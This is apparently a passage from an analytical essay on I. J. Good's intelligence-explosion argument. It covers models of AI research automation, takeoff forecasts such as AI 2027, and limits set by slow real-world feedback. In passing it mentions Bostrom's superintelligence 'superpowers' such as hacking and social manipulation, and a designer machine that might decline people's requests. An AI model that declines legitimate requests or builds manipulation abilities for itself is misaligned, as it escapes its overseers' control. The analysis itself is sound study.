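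Strength at one task makes up only partly for weakness at another. Tadepalli's central value for the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, which corresponds to a p of about −0.64 in the earlier formula for combining the ingredients of design. The weakest-ingredient argument therefore applies in a moderate form. If a share h of the tasks remains for people alone, research can never exceed

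(what people could do without AI) × (1/h)^2.56,

however cheap AI becomes. The exponent is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.61). Research also can't exceed the combined labour of people and AI, so a machine that can do every task slowly doesn't achieve much either.

The table applies Tadepalli's formula to a few invented cases. Each entry is total research as a multiple of what the people could do alone.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to the human workforce | AI labour 100 times the human workforce | AI labour 10,000 times the human workforce |
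|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 2 | 68 | 315 |
| 99% | 2 | 101 | 7,800 |

Large gains require AI that can do a wide range of tasks and supplies more labour than people do. Increasing AI's labour from 100 to 10,000 times that of the human workforce adds almost nothing if it can do only half the tasks, and widening its range from 50% to 99% of tasks adds nothing if it supplies no more labour than people do.

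In this model, capability and efficiency each have their own version of r, and both must exceed 1 for growth to eventually speed up and lead to an explosion. The share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking, which keeps raising the ceiling, so an explosion can happen without AI ever doing every task.

For efficiency, Tadepalli combined four estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed result has fallen, and found that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Research staff at leading companies have grown about 2.4 times a year. The return is the ratio of the logarithms of these two growth rates, 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. A return of 1.07 means that each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly above the minimum of 2 needed to keep up the pace.

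Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Anthropic has made one for its own work but released only the totals. Tadepalli instead used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

1. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power.
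2. Long tasks make up a limited share of all working hours. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people.
3. He divides the resulting rate by the growth of research staff and adjusts for how well other tasks can make up for the ones AI can't do.

The estimated capability return is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Each doubling of research effort cuts the share of tasks left to people by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the ceiling on research about elevenfold.

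The central estimates of both returns exceed 1, but both intervals include values below 1. Tadepalli therefore ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from its plausible range. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations, which in his model means an intelligence explosion. In 37% only capability improved fast enough, in 7% only efficiency did, and in 7% neither did. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

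His finding that efficiency is the bottleneck is more robust, since efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Efficiency is also the main source of uncertainty, because published rates of efficiency progress differ by more than a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

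If these figures are right, AI's range within AI research is widening quickly enough for an explosion, and whether one happens depends more on how cheaply AI does the work. But the capability estimate is weakly supported. Only 15 of METR's tasks with measured times took people longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Tadepalli has to extrapolate from these to projects that last weeks or months.

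He also assumes that a system can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, which treats differences in the kind of ability a task requires as differences in length. METR's tasks have automatic scoring and a clear scope, so performance on them is weak evidence of the ability to choose a research direction. Ord notes that even an infinite time horizon would mean only perfect reliability on tasks like these, and the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. GPT-6's debugging failures suggest that some tasks are hard for AI for reasons other than their length.

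Two further simplifications affect the result. Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that runs automated researchers but not the computing power for their experiments, so it doesn't address the limit that Whitfill and Wu examined. It also treats an AI that surpasses the best people at a task as merely more efficient at that task, so it doesn't capture an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement.

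Breadth therefore matters, but only across the tasks that make up AI research. In Tadepalli's model, a machine that could do only half of these tasks, however well, would multiply human research by about six at most. The design-only premise is consistent with this limit if "design" covers the whole job, including debugging, reviewing other systems' work and choosing what to try.

Tom Cunningham and colleagues also separated capability from efficiency in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026). According to Tadepalli, their approach makes fewer assumptions about how research works but also makes less use of historical data. They ask when AI would be enough to accelerate progress without more staff or chips. Citing their analysis, Chan and colleagues say that productivity gains have not yet reached that threshold, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. A better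 estimate requires knowing how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, and much of that information exists only inside the companies.

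## What follows if only design ability grows

If the more favourable estimates are right, and machines both take over AI research and keep accelerating it, their skill at designing machines would explode as Good predicted. But he also concluded that human intelligence would fall far behind and that people would need to make no further inventions. Anyone who assumes only that machines surpass humans at designing machines has to check each of these conclusions separately.

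### Good's three conclusions

The conclusion that machines get ever better at designing machines requires no ability besides design. It still depends on the returns to research, as it did in Good's argument. But once better software can get no more out of existing chips, machines that are to keep getting better would have to improve the chips and the factories that make them, which takes a lot of physics, chemistry and engineering. Good's phrase "the design of machines" covers that work, but a premise limited to superiority at AI research supports rapid improvement only up to the limits of software.

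If only design ability grows, people fall far behind machines at design. Good's claim that human intelligence falls far behind doesn't follow, because on his definition people trail at every activity. The descendants of the narrow machine described earlier could reach an average score in the thousands through design alone, without surpassing people at anything else.

Good's claim could be true without a single all-round machine. People would be just as far behind if, for every intellectual activity, some machine far surpassed the best person at it. Even then, "every" must allow a few exceptions. A careful child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, for example, so no machine will ever far surpass people at that.

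Good's remaining conclusion was that a docile ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. A machine superior only at AI research would be, at most, the last AI system people need to design. They might still want a malaria vaccine or a cheaper battery, which skill at improving training algorithms doesn't produce. But machines could end the need for human invention without leaving human intelligence far behind. They wouldn't have to write good poetry or surpass the best human inventors. A million machines that each matched a competent biochemist might make human biochemists unnecessary, even if the best human biochemists were still better than any machine.

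Both conclusions therefore need a link between design ability and other abilities. The link could be spillover, in which other abilities rise along with design skill, or construction, in which the superior designer deliberately builds systems that have the missing abilities.

### Spillover and construction

Gains in design ability spill over if whatever produces them also makes the machine better at other things, as Good seems to have expected of a larger artificial brain. But the other abilities have to keep rising until they pass the level in question, here well above the best human, as in Chalmers's formal condition on H.

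Whether other abilities grow along with design ability depends partly on how developers build each generation. If they make each system larger and train it on more of everything, its other abilities will probably improve too. If they train it only on problems in AI research and judge it only by its research results, there is no particular reason to expect its other abilities to improve. Those abilities could even decline if the developers save computing power by leaving out training that isn't needed for research.

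Chalmers suggested that a designer may be able to build a machine with an ability the designer lacks, and people have done this many times. For example, the programmers who built AlphaGo Zero could not play Go anywhere near as well as their program.

Bostrom relied on construction in the sixth chapter of *Superintelligence*. He doubted that a very high score on an intelligence test would reveal what a machine could do, since the machine might consist of special-purpose algorithms that answer test questions with "superhuman efficiency but not much else". So he described machines by the kinds of task at which they might excel, which he called "superpowers". These include hacking, social manipulation and intelligence amplification. Intelligence amplification means making minds more intelligent, and it covers skills such as AI programming.

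Bostrom singled out intelligence amplification because, he wrote, a system with enough of it has all other intellectual abilities within its "indirect reach". This means that the system can acquire any ability it lacks by developing new skills or building something that has them. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, considers a machine that uses its strength in AI research to give itself social skills. Bostrom therefore warned against picturing a mature superintelligence as a clever but awkward nerd, even if the machine that began the process fitted that description.

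This is the most direct answer to the worry that a narrow designer stays narrow, but it depends on how much skill is "enough". If "enough" means enough to build any ability, the claim is true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide whether a given machine has that skill. If it means only that the machine is much better than people at AI research, the claim could be false. An AI researcher knows training methods, but building a system that does good biology also takes some way to recognise good biology, which the researcher may lack.

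Spillover produces a broad machine whether or not anyone wants one, while construction happens only if someone decides on it and sets aside the computer chips. Construction may also leave the designer as narrow as before, with the new abilities in separate systems. A company racing to improve its AI might put every chip into AI research and leave biology for later. Waiting could make sense, because next year's designer might build a biology system at a fraction of today's cost. People could also forbid the construction of a system with superhuman powers of persuasion, but such a ban would be harder to apply to an ability that arrived as a by-product.

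The ability to design machines is nearly enough to support Good's last conclusion, that people would need to make no further inventions. If people can ask the designer for a machine that invents vaccines, they don't have to invent either the vaccine or the machine. The designer would then be the last thing they needed to invent, although it couldn't invent most things itself. Good's proviso that the machine be docile matters here, because if the designer declined such requests, people would have to do the inventing themselves.

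### How large a step the forecasters expect

In the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional American company that automates coding in early 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. When they published it, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. The supporting *Takeoff Forecast* contains the most explicit estimate of the gap between ability at AI research and ability at everything else. In it, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide the development of superintelligence into stages, and assume that the first arrives in March 2027 and that computing power for training does not increase.

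| Stage | What the AI can do | Median date | Speed of software progress, compared with people working without AI | Time people alone would need to reach the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job in AI research, faster and in many copies | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human AI researcher's job, faster and in many copies | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
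| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | April 2028 | 2,000 times | – |

A superintelligent AI researcher more than meets the design-only premise. Kokotajlo and Lifland call an AI "vastly better" than a company's best researcher if its lead over that researcher, measured in doublings, is twice that researcher's lead over the company's median one. They asked eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the best. For choosing and interpreting experiments alone, the median answer was 3.25 times. Applying that factor twice gives about 10, which is how the speed of research rises from 25 times to 250.

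Artificial superintelligence has the same kind of lead at every cognitive task, measured against whole professions. This is close to Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, but it quantifies how "far" the machine must surpass humans. It also arrives at the end of the explosion rather than at the start, where Good placed his machine.

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the gap between the superintelligent researcher and superintelligence as the sum of two distances, each in units of the jump between the two researcher stages.

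- The machine has to extend its lead in AI research to the standard for the whole field, which they put at a little less than one jump.
- It has to reach the same standard at every other cognitive task, which they put at about half a jump.

They gave one brief reason for the half jump. They expected many of an outstanding AI researcher's skills to carry over to other fields (spillover), especially after training in environments designed to teach general skills (construction).

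By their formula, this leaves little time for breadth. With their central figures, the superhuman researcher takes 15 years of research by people alone, counted from the beginning, and the superintelligent researcher takes another 19. One jump multiplies the total by about 2.25. Half a jump for breadth multiplies it by the square root of that, 1.5, which raises it from about 34 years to 51. This adds roughly 17 years of human research, or 25 days at 250 times human speed. If breadth took five jumps, it would add about 1,900 years of human research, or nearly eight years at the same speed.

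The forecast does not rule out the longer figure. Kokotajlo and Lifland made the estimate by judgement, and their 80% interval for the whole final stage runs from about four days to more than a century. Four professional forecasters gave independent estimates for the earlier gaps but not for this one. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said the method's biggest weakness was the estimates of how long people would take on their own. He had made some of them by roughly extrapolating Kokotajlo's ideas to later stages.

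In December 2025 the same group, the AI Futures Project, replaced the method with its *AI Futures Model*, which adds a stage called top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI. A TED-AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which in practice means it can do 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. Under the new model, a superhuman AI researcher has to match the best human researchers but no longer has to be faster or more numerous. It differs from TED-AI almost entirely in breadth.

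However, the model derives general ability from ability at AI research instead of forecasting it separately. The AI Futures Project calls this translation "very rough". A future in which machines became extraordinary researchers but stayed mediocre at everything else would hardly show up in such a model, because it assumes that research ability translates into general ability and estimates only how much.

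The new model predicted a slower median path to superintelligence than the old one, mainly because it estimated in a new way how quickly AI gets better at choosing research directions and experiments. The forecasters still disagree about that rate. According to the AI Futures Project, replacing Kokotajlo's value with Lifland's lengthens the time between fully automated coding and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave a median of two years for the whole path and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than about ten.

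The forecast dates have since moved later and then earlier. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put the path to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. By November, METR's assessment of Anthropic had led them to revise that view. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development, and they give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. They therefore think it about as likely as not that AI will match experts at nearly everything by the end of the same year it masters AI research. However, METR's evidence was about the speed of AI research, so it can't confirm that mastery of research would extend to other work.

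### What could break the bridge

A designer can build a system with a new ability only if it can tell when the system is getting better. This is fairly easy in AI research because, as Chan and colleagues explain, AI agents can quickly test changes to AI systems and see which ones help. They note that advances in biology may depend on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world.

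Thinking faster does little to shorten the wait for experimental results. Suppose that mastering some skill takes 1,000 trials, which must run one after another because each depends on the result of the last. If a trial takes an hour, as a small computing experiment might, the series takes six weeks. If a trial takes a month, as it might with living cells, the series takes 83 years. A better designer might learn as much from 100 trials, which would cut the 83 years to about eight, or might replace most of the trials with a simulation. But someone has to check a simulation of a cell against real cells, and nobody knows how far intelligence can make up for missing observations.

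The estimate of 25 days for breadth assumes that all the work speeds up 250 times. If just a tenth of the 17 years were spent waiting for results from outside the computer, the waiting alone would take 20 months.

Chan and colleagues warn that AI could become superhuman in narrow domains, such as mathematics and cyber security, long before it becomes superhuman in general. They give this as one reason the effects on society might come more slowly and leave more time to respond. Applied to Good's argument, this means an explosion in design could be well under way while people are still better at many other activities. Chan and colleagues add that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, since experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory compliance all take time. These delays would remain even if the generality premise were true, because a machine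 that surpasses people at every intellectual activity would still have to wait for clinical trials to finish.

Slow feedback is a bigger obstacle to machines far surpassing human inventors than to machines replacing them. Where human examples are good, learning from them may bring machines to the level of a competent expert without new trials. To go well beyond that level, machines need another source of feedback because, as Chan and colleagues point out, people may struggle to provide useful demonstrations for a system that is already better than they are. With enough expert-level machines, people might not need to invent anything, even in fields where the best human inventors remained unsurpassed.

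A slow experiment doesn't give people a lasting advantage either, since a human inventor has to wait for the same result. People stay ahead where they have learned things from experience that they never wrote down, such as a surgeon's feel for tissue or a diplomat's sense of when to stop talking. Machines could gather that experience only as fast as operations and negotiations take place. This could delay the outcomes Good predicts in his last two conclusions by years or decades, but it doesn't refute them.

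Abilities that nobody knows how to test are a harder case. People disagree about what counts as good moral judgement, and to a lesser extent about what counts as good poetry. Even if a machine designed to win people's approval did so every time, critics could still deny that its judgement was better than a wise person's. More chips or faster research wouldn't settle the dispute. Good's definition has the same problem, because it requires the machine to far surpass people at these activities too and gives no way to tell whether it has.
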